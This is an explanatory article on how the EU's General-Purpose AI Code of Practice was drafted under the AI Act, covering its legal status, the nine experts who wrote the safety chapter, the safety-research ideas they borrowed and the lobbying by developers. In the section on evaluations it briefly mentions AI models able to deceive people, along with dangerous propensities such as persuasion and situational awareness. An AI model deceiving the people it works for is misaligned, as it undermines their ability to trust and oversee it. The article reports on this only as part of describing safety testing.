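# Safety researchers and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

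## What the Code is and what the AI Act left it to settle

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, which include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The Code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code at the invitation of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Nine of them, several from AI safety and governance institutes, wrote Safety and Security, the longest of its three chapters, which covers only the most advanced models. Developers lobbied over the drafts, and the US government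 wrote to oppose the Code.

How much those nine people could decide depended on the AI Act, which sets out which companies have duties and, in broad terms, what those duties are. The Act gives little detail on how companies should carry them out, and most of the later disputes were about that.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Article 53(1) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model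 under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation or give information to those companies, unless the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires the provider to evaluate the model in order to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks more generally, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

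Annexes to the Act list what the Article 53 documentation must contain, but nothing comparable explains how to assess a risk under Article 55. That article requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", "adequate" cybersecurity, and incident reports "without undue delay". It doesn't specify which dangers a company must test for, whether an outsider has to do any of the testing, or what result should stop a release. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on implementation.

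Incident reporting shows how much room those phrases leave. A provider's lawyers could defend a range of readings of "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter replaces the phrase with deadlines that depend on the harm, such as two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Lawmakers had not set these deadlines, so the Code's drafters had to judge how long to allow.

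### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities ..." that has a significant impact on the EU market. On a strict reading of "specific", a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily falls outside the definition, however serious it is. The impact on the market can come from the reach of the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from one model into the many products that other companies have built on it.

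Two features of this definition mattered to people who worry about catastrophic risk. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms, so a provider cannot dismiss a danger merely because it has not happened yet. But it names no particular hazard. Examples appear only in the recitals, the explanatory preamble to an EU law, which has no binding force of its own. "Society as a whole" is broad enough to cover both engineered pandemics and declining trust in news, so somebody would have to decide which risks to include.

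The Act's test for which models fall into the category is more concrete. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

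Capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 of these operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to do that many. When the Code came out, CSET put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk category. Farrell and Emborg (2025), who work on AI policy at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above the threshold.

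Compute has a major advantage as a legal test because a provider can calculate it before training ends, without having to agree with anyone about what a dangerous capability looks like. But it measures the scale of the training run, which is only an indirect indicator of danger, so the presumption is rebuttable. A provider whose model is over the threshold can try to show that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

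The definition refers to "the most advanced models," a group that changes as AI improves, but its proxy remains fixed at 10^25 until someone changes it. As training runs grow, more models will cross that threshold while sitting well behind the frontier, and their providers will have an increasingly strong case for rebuttal. The Commission can adjust the threshold through secondary legislation, which is probably the only way to keep it consistent with the definition.

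A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Farrell and Emborg explain that Commission guidelines presume this when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning by a business customer uses far less, so in practice the Article 55 duties stay with the few companies that train the largest models.

### Why a code

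The EU normally turns a broad legal duty into engineering practice through a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards by consensus among many parties. Farrell and Emborg estimate that this usually takes up to three years, and longer for technical subjects or where the bodies coordinate with international standards. The duties on general-purpose models were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In August 2025 the Commission had not yet drafted a request for standards on these models, and Farrell and Emborg did not expect the standards before August 2027.

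Article 56 fills the interval by directing the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The office may invite providers to take part, with civil society, academics and independent experts in support. The article also lists what a code has to cover, including the type and nature of the systemic risks and the measures and procedures for assessing and managing them. With these two items, lawmakers delegated the questions that Article 55 leaves open to the drafters of a voluntary document.

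A code spells out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and cannot add to them, so opponents could object on legal grounds, as well as on cost, to any measure that seemed to go beyond those articles. The drafters also had a deadline of 2 May 2025, which they missed by about ten weeks. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. Blocking the Code would therefore not have freed developers from the duties, and they might have lost the chance to negotiate the text.

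The Code may also remain the interim measure for longer than planned. Farrell and Emborg note that the timing of any request for standards depends largely on how well the Code works.

### The three chapters

The finished Code contains twelve commitments, each with measures that describe what a signatory has to do. The Transparency chapter has one commitment and supplies a standard form for the Article 53 documentation. The Copyright chapter also has one commitment and covers a company's copyright policy, including how its web crawlers should treat sites whose owners have reserved their rights.

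The other ten commitments make up the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the obligations in Article 55. A signatory writes a Framework, a general description of how it assesses systemic risks, limits them and decides whether they are acceptable. It then applies the Framework to each model by identifying the risks, analysing them through evaluations and other evidence, and comparing the results with criteria set in advance. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its findings and its reasons for releasing the model. Further commitments cover security, responsibility for this work within the company, incidents and record-keeping.

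### What signing does in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are binding whether or not a company signs. Published accounts disagree on the exact legal value of a signature. CSET writes that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. The Code's opening objectives, however, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

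Those two descriptions are more similar than they look, because a presumption of conformity is not conclusive either. A company that benefits from one is presumed to comply, and the regulator has to show that it broke the law. The phrase in the Code therefore does not settle the matter, and the answer has to come from the statute.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2), in nearly identical words, treat codes and standards differently. Providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only compliance with a harmonised standard "grants" a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

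In recital 41 of the regulation amending the AI Act, adopted on 8 July 2026, EU lawmakers wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital's citation of Article 54(2) must be an error for 55(2), since Article 54 is about providers' representatives in the EU.) A recital is not binding by itself, but this one agrees with the plain text of the articles. CSET's description is therefore wrong and the Code's is right. A signatory may offer its adherence as proof, but the Commission remains free to find that proof insufficient.

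A related mistake is to say that endorsement gave the Code "general validity", as the law firm Latham & Watkins does in *EU AI Act*. That term comes from the original Article 56(6), which allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding form of secondary legislation. In the summer of 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, took the lesser step of assessing the Code as adequate. Two weeks after the duties began to apply, Farrell and Emborg still described an implementing act as something the Commission might or might not adopt. The 2026 amendment removed the power altogether, on the reasoning that a document with so little legal effect did not need it. Article 53(4) refers at one point to an "approved" code, which left room to argue that an adequacy assessment was not enough. The amendment's Recital 41 addresses this by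 stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. According to Farrell and Emborg's summary of its guidelines, the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, trusts them more, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will usually have to answer in more detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the chapters it leaves out.

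In day-to-day work, a large company may notice little difference between this and a presumption of conformity, but the difference would matter in a dispute. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that drops a measure has not automatically broken the law, though it has given up its easiest way of showing compliance. A signatory that follows every measure could still, in principle, lose a dispute over whether it complied with the Act.

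### When the duties began to bind

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the Code came out. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall or fine a provider of general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes uses in areas such as biometrics, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

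Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer grace period, until 2 August 2027. All four models that CSET gave as examples of systemic risk belong to that group.

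## The nine experts who wrote the safety chapter

The AI Act gives independent experts only a supporting role in a code of practice. In early summer 2024, the AI Office seemed to be planning a much smaller exercise than the one it eventually ran.

### How outsiders came to hold the pen

In early July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the drafting. Days later, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped draft the Act, protested by letter. They objected that the Commission meant to involve only developers at first, which could let those companies define the practices "on their own terms" (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). On 30 July the AI Office published an open call for participants and for independent experts to chair the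 work.

Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the office leaned towards a closed process, but opened it after public and political pressure and went as far as appointing independent chairs. The dates fit her account, but pressure may not explain the chairs. In their letter, as ANSA reported it, the MEPs demanded wider participation and did not mention independent drafters.

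The AI Office probably took the idea of independent academic chairs from an earlier code. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Zenner and Kutterer (2024) write that auditors found the EU's 2018 code on disinformation weak, that Commission staff then pushed its participants into appointing an independent academic as chair, and that the AI Office used this experience as a blueprint. Kai Zenner ran the office of the MEP Axel Voss, and Cornelia Kutterer advised SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They also urged the AI Office to appoint well-known experts from outside the EU, because many leading safety experts worked there and foreign companies might then cooperate more readily.

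### Who was chosen

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria for chairs and vice-chairs: expertise, the ability to run a large drafting process, and independence. Applicants had to declare their interests and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The office offered no pay, although it expected weekly work, with intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025.

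Those terms largely explain who got the job. Most people with experience testing the largest models worked for the companies that built them, which ruled them out. The rest needed another source of income, so university researchers and non-profit staff were the natural candidates.

The selection was hard to follow from outside. A week before the first meeting, Voss and two other MEPs, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate text in so little time. Bertuzzi (2024) added in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The Commission named 13 experts on 30 September, the day the work began. Kroet (2024) noted in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the MEPs still had no answer.

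Four of the 13 dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other nine led the three groups on systemic risk. The details below come from the Commission's notice of that day, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished.

| Expert | Role | Post in September 2024 | Earlier or other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | Research on AI for science and medicine, and on making it safe and reliable |
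| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Doctoral work on algorithmic bias; founder of the non-profit AI for People |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Independent systems designer | Helped build two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute; previously at DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila | Pioneer of deep learning; 2018 Turing Award |
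| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Doctoral candidate, Cambridge | Adviser to the UK technology secretary; co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Fellow at two Stanford centres for technology policy and AI | MEP from 2009 to 2019 |
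| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Doctoral candidate, Stanford | Research on technical AI governance; fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Deputy director of GovAI, a research institute; UK Cabinet Office |

Two of the nine were safety researchers in the narrow sense, meaning people who test models for dangerous behaviour or work on technical ways to prevent it. Zacherl had helped build several teams, including one that evaluates autonomous systems. Bengio, whom the notice introduces only as a pioneer of deep learning, had turned to safety by 2024 and was chairing the international report that Privitera was writing. The count rises to seven if the term also covers people who study how governments and companies should control advanced models, since that adds Privitera, Rajkumar, Anderljung,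 Ziosi and Reuel. Samwald is a borderline case because safety was one of his several interests. Schaake was a politician and writer on technology policy who knew from experience how the EU makes law.

Several of the nine already had ties to one another. Rajkumar and Zacherl had both helped set up the same British institute. Rajkumar had also done research at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so all three leaders of the mitigation group had a prior connection. The overlap probably made it easier to agree on a text quickly, but it also meant that fewer schools of thought shaped it. None of the nine was a lawyer, which mattered because opponents could attack any measure for exceeding the Act. The Commission listed seven of them under EU countries, but six held posts outside the EU.

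### From the first meeting to publication

Around 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary. Caroli reports that academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of participants, industry 21 per cent and model providers 4 per cent. Participants could join any of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with the duties on models with systemic risk: how to identify and assess risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should organise the work internally.

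The chairs started from almost 430 submissions to a public consultation that the AI Office had launched alongside the call. In each round, the chairs released a draft, participants commented in online meetings or in writing within about two weeks, and the chairs revised the text. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, a privilege that campaign groups later attacked.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, after only about six weeks of work. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs admitted that it lacked detail and that they had not had time to add more. They filled the gaps with boxed questions to participants, such as what makes an outside evaluator suitable. The second draft, published on 19 December, grew from 36 pages to 66 and led to group meetings and developer workshops in January. The third draft came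 out on 11 March 2025 and contained 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission (2025).

The drafters originally planned to finish in April. By the end of March the Commission, on a page titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, was promising a final version "from May 2025". The legal deadline of 2 May passed without one. Comments and meetings continued, and the final text came out on 10 July with ten safety commitments instead of 16. Drafters can merge commitments without weakening them, so the lower number alone is little evidence of a weaker code. A more serious problem for anyone tracing the changes is that the Commission published no draft between March and July, when lobbying was intense.

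### What the chairs could decide

On paper, the chairs had a great deal of freedom. Unlike the European standards bodies, they did not have to reach a consensus, and the plenary never voted. The AI Office told them to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. They could therefore keep or drop a measure against the wishes of most participants.

The Commission controlled nearly all of the process around the drafting. Its AI Office selected the chairs, decided who was eligible to take part, wrote the consultation questions and set the timetable. It gave the risk assessment group a proposed list of risks to start from and provided legal advice during drafting. It also wrote the template for the public summary of training data itself, although Article 56 lists that summary among the subjects for a code. In the second draft, the office inserted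 a box suggesting that it might define systemic risk in its own guidelines, which would have taken one of the most important questions away from the experts.

The office had also planned to have one chair coordinate all four groups, but it never filled that role. The transparency, copyright and safety texts came to differ in style and structure and became separate chapters. The three groups on systemic risk produced the safety chapter together, with all nine experts as its authors.

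The nine experts could not put their text into effect on their own. The AI Office and the AI Board had to judge it adequate, and companies had to be willing to sign it. The experts therefore had good reason to find out before publication what the Commission and the developers would refuse. The AI Office and the Board finished their assessments by 1 August, three weeks after publication, which suggests that most of the bargaining was already over.

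### What safety research supplied

Much of the first draft came from ideas that AI companies and safety researchers had developed over the previous two years. The clearest example is the safety framework, in which a company describes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks.

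The nine experts cite the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit as sources. Measure 7 of their draft committed every signatory to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", which the final Code calls the Framework.

The idea of risk tiers came from the same documents. OpenAI graded risk from low to critical, and Anthropic defined safety levels with increasingly strict precautions. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. The first draft has almost the same test. A signatory would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and match each tier to the protections it required.

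The chairs called this an "if-then" requirement: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, with indicators Z as a guide. If tests showed that a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, the company would already have written down the required response, perhaps stronger filters on the model's answers and tighter protection against theft of the model. Deciding in advance helps because a finished product and a launch date would give the company a reason to be lenient. The chairs left the tiers open and asked participants whether a standard or consensus was forming, which suggests they did not think the science had settled the matter.

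The third idea was to test models directly for dangerous abilities. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues including Anderljung and Bengio, had made the case for this. The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to. The Code's first draft lists "dangerous model capabilities" and "dangerous model propensities" separately. Several capabilities from the paper reappear there, including long-horizon planning, situational awareness, persuasion and the acquisition of weapons.

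The chairs drew on evaluators' existing testing methods. They named red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. They also wanted serious elicitation, in which testers use fine-tuning, careful prompting and extra software to bring out everything a model can do. Without that effort, a company might wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. Testing would continue during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every six months after release.

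That fourfold interval matches the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The chairs offered it only as an example and did not cite the policy, so the link is an inference, but a coincidence is unlikely given that OpenAI's framework used a twofold increase. The link to the Seoul commitments is explicit, because the chairs name them.

Developers had already written some of the first draft's ideas into their own voluntary policies. The nine experts added reporting to a regulator. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes and is usually the only judge of whether it has followed it. Under the draft, a signatory had to send the AI Office the same report that it used for its own decision.

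### Safety organisations in the wider process

Other safety bodies played a smaller role. The AI Office invited the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, to the plenary as observers. Non-profits could join if they met the eligibility rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the office approved nearly 400 organisations of all kinds.

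One of them was Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers and civil society groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* counts the organisation among the nearly 1,000 stakeholders who helped develop the text, along with AI safety experts. This establishes that it took part, but influence is much harder to show. The chairs received comments from hundreds of people and did not indicate in the first draft which submissions had led to which measures. An outside comment may have changed nothing if several groups asked for the same thing and some of the chairs had argued for it in print before the process began.

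### Objections to the experts and their mandate

Shortly after the first draft came out, Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers from Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, complained that the chairs were "academically skewed". In *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2024), written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, they warned that the text might neglect practical experience. They also thought that developers, at 4 per cent of participants, had too small a role, given that they were the only companies the Code was meant to bind.

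The description of the chairs is fair, but the independence rule made that kind of skew almost inevitable. A chair employed by a developer would have been drafting rules for their own employer. Several of the nine had also worked in government or industry. The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because headcount matters little in a plenary that never votes, and the separate workshops let developers speak directly to the people writing the text.

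Padova and Thess also worried that the Code would go beyond the Act, for instance by requiring third-party audits. They cited the consultation questionnaire as evidence. The AI Office had written it before appointing any chairs, so any overreach began inside the Commission.

Their other demand was that the office stay "in the driver's seat" and give outside consultants only administrative work. Campaigners on the opposite side of the debate shared the concern about consultants. The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, won the contract to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone, for example, had announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the Copilot assistant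 in French companies.

The AI Office had described the contractors' job as logistical, but its examples included "consolidating inputs". When the chairs have a few weeks to consider hundreds of submissions, whoever condenses them can affect what the chairs notice. The complaint shows a conflict of interest, but showing that the conflict affected the text would require evidence of a slanted summary.

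A deeper objection concerns accountability, since nobody elected the 13 experts and the Act does not describe their role. The usual answer is that their text had no legal effect until public bodies had assessed it. That is reasonable as a matter of law, but it leaves unclear who was responsible for a particular sentence. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, made the process somewhat more open by publishing a record of his contacts in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

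According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of MEPs accused the Commission in July 2025 of allowing last-minute changes that removed provisions on public transparency and weakened those on assessing and reducing risk, without consulting Parliament. Benifei and his Irish colleague Michael McNamara belonged to that group, yet CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that both men praised the Code for balancing industry's concerns against civil society's demands. The two positions are compatible, since the Code could be worth having even if the late changes weakened it. The nine experts would know who asked for those changes and why, but they all signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI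 Office's written approval.

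## What developers and trade groups asked for

The largest developers had bargaining power because the Commission wanted them to sign the Code. CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, used this power the day the second draft came out, warning in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" unless the next draft was much better.

"As it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft," Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said at a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*. He complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act in unworkable ways. He also objected to "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*.

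Kaplan refused the second draft but left Meta free to sign a later one. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) overstate his position in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* when they write that Meta announced in February that it would not sign the Code. Meta did refuse the final text in July, but Kaplan's words do not show that it had already decided to.

Google was less blunt. Its executive Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). About a week after the two companies' criticism, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The timing suggests that the threats affected at least what the Commission said in public, but Virkkunen might have made the same promise anyway, because the Commission already wanted simpler rules. EPRS (2025), the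 European Parliament's research service, links that policy to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's lagging innovation.

### Demands on the safety chapter

Companies kept many of their lobbying papers on the Code confidential. Two detailed ones are public because lobbyists in Germany file papers in the Lobbyregister, a public register run by the German parliament. Neither paper is signed, but Microsoft Deutschland and Google Germany almost certainly filed them. The time stamps on the register's files for the papers match, to the second, those in its detailed entry for Microsoft Deutschland (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) and in the equivalent entry for Google Germany.

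Responding to the second draft in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments would create bottlenecks and might expose its intellectual property. It also wanted the Code's list of risks to include only those that a developer can reduce in the model itself. It complained that writing reports every six months would keep "essential personnel away from core business".

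Google got part of what it wanted on reports. According to law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the final Code still requires a company to update its Model Report at least every six months, but only for its most capable models and only while it is actively developing them. A company can skip the update if, for example, the model has not changed.

CCIA Europe made a broader legal objection, writing that EU lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment when they negotiated the Act and that the drafters were bringing it back. It said the same about treating small and large developers differently. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the Act, since Article 56(5) required a code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity.

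Microsoft's paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is more useful because it proposes specific amendments.

| Provision in the third draft | What Microsoft asked for |
|---|---|
| Outside assessment before and after release | Make it optional |
| Harmful manipulation among the risks every signatory must assess | Move it to the optional risks |
| A first risk assessment within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model | Remove it and merge parts into the Framework and Model Report |
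| Reports on "near-misses" | Make them voluntary and require reports only on confirmed serious incidents |
| Qualifications, such as a PhD, for internal testing teams | Remove them until verifiable standards exist |
| Tests in the major European languages | Test only in languages the company claims to support |

Microsoft pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing, and said that qualified outside assessors were scarce and the science of testing was young. It wanted the Code to encourage an outside assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The expertise condition, which each company would have judged for itself, would have exempted most of the companies the chapter was written for, because they employ many of the people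 who know how to test these models.

Microsoft's objection to the early assessment is stronger. Four weeks after notification, a company may still be training the model, and later training can change what it can do. Microsoft argued that a report at that stage would be incomplete and misleading. But safety researchers wanted early assessments so that a company would plan its safeguards before it had a dangerous model, and a report written at release comes too late for that.

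Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. The drafters did not accept this argument, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the final Code requires every signatory to assess.

The most persistent complaint about the safety chapter concerned external risk assessments. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe criticised "burdensome external risk assessments" when the third draft came out, Euronews reported. On 26 May 2025, ten trade associations repeated the complaint in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025) and also objected to complex notification and reporting requirements.

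There is much less on record about what the other two well-known developers, OpenAI and Mistral, asked for. The published accounts mention that OpenAI was invited to the chairs' workshops but don't describe any specific demands it made. The best evidence of Mistral's position is a letter its chief executive signed in July to request a delay. The letter did not discuss the safety measures.

### Demands on copyright and transparency

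Copyright seems to have been a bigger fight than external evaluation. A staff member at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The trade body BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Publishers and authors pushed in the opposite direction. STM, an association of academic publishers, warned in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that the March draft could undermine existing legal protections.

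Google objected to the second draft's rules on checking datasets obtained from others and respecting rights holders' opt-outs. It proposed that both rules require only "reasonable efforts". The third draft changed the dataset rule to require developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", wording unusually close to Google's request.

Developers lost much of that gain after the third draft. According to Freshfields, the final chapter replaces qualified language with firm commitments throughout. On outside datasets, though, the changes after the third draft gave developers more than Google had asked for, because none of the five measures in the final copyright chapter deals with checking those datasets.

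On transparency, developers and trade groups usually argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The SIIA, a US trade body, had raised this in the consultation before the first draft. Google opposed giving exact counts of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of its computing infrastructure. Microsoft wanted to report training data in ranges and to leave out the computing power needed to run a finished model. The final documentation form still covers the energy a model uses when it runs.

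Developers did not all agree. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and was invited to the provider workshops, responded to the third draft two days after its release. In *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), it complained that the chairs had weakened transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations, which depend on information from large developers to build on their models or study them.

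### The request for a two-year pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the heads of dozens of European companies urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act. Their open letter was published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The delay would have covered the rules for high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start four weeks later. AFP reported 46 signatories in a story on SpaceDaily, and the published list later grew to 58. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral.

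The letter had little to do with the safety chapter. Most signatories ran companies that use AI but do not train the largest models. Mistral, which trains general-purpose models, had a more direct interest. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier that year that Europe's main problems were fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. The executives' complaint about timing was fair, since the Code was late and companies would have only weeks to read it before the duties applied.

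Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission declined to offer a general grace period at that stage. The duties on general-purpose models began on time. In March 2026, Facebook Germany was still asking for a pause in the Act's implementation, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

### The study of lobbying

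Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that investigate corporate influence, published a study of the drafting on 30 April 2025. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code.

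Their main evidence was about access. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, could attend the providers' workshops with the chairs. They made up nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, these participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool called Slido and voted on them. The AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat during the meetings, and could do little more than react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

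The European Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second claim is wrong, because the Commission itself announced separate workshops for providers and for member states when it published the second draft. A better defence would have been that everyone could comment in writing. According to the study, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

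In an article on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious allegation that a few US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year and may have known people involved, but they did not name the companies or give a date. If the claim is true, those companies could negotiate over wording that other participants had not seen.

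Access gave a company an opportunity to persuade the chairs, but it doesn't prove that they changed anything as a result. Proving that would require finding a request that came before a change and ruling out other reasons for the change, such as a legal problem or similar comments from other groups. The study comes closest to doing this with illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make it an optional risk, and the third draft did so. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated and fairly good evidence that they had some influence. But the drafters could also have concluded that discrimination does not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, because much weaker models can discriminate too.

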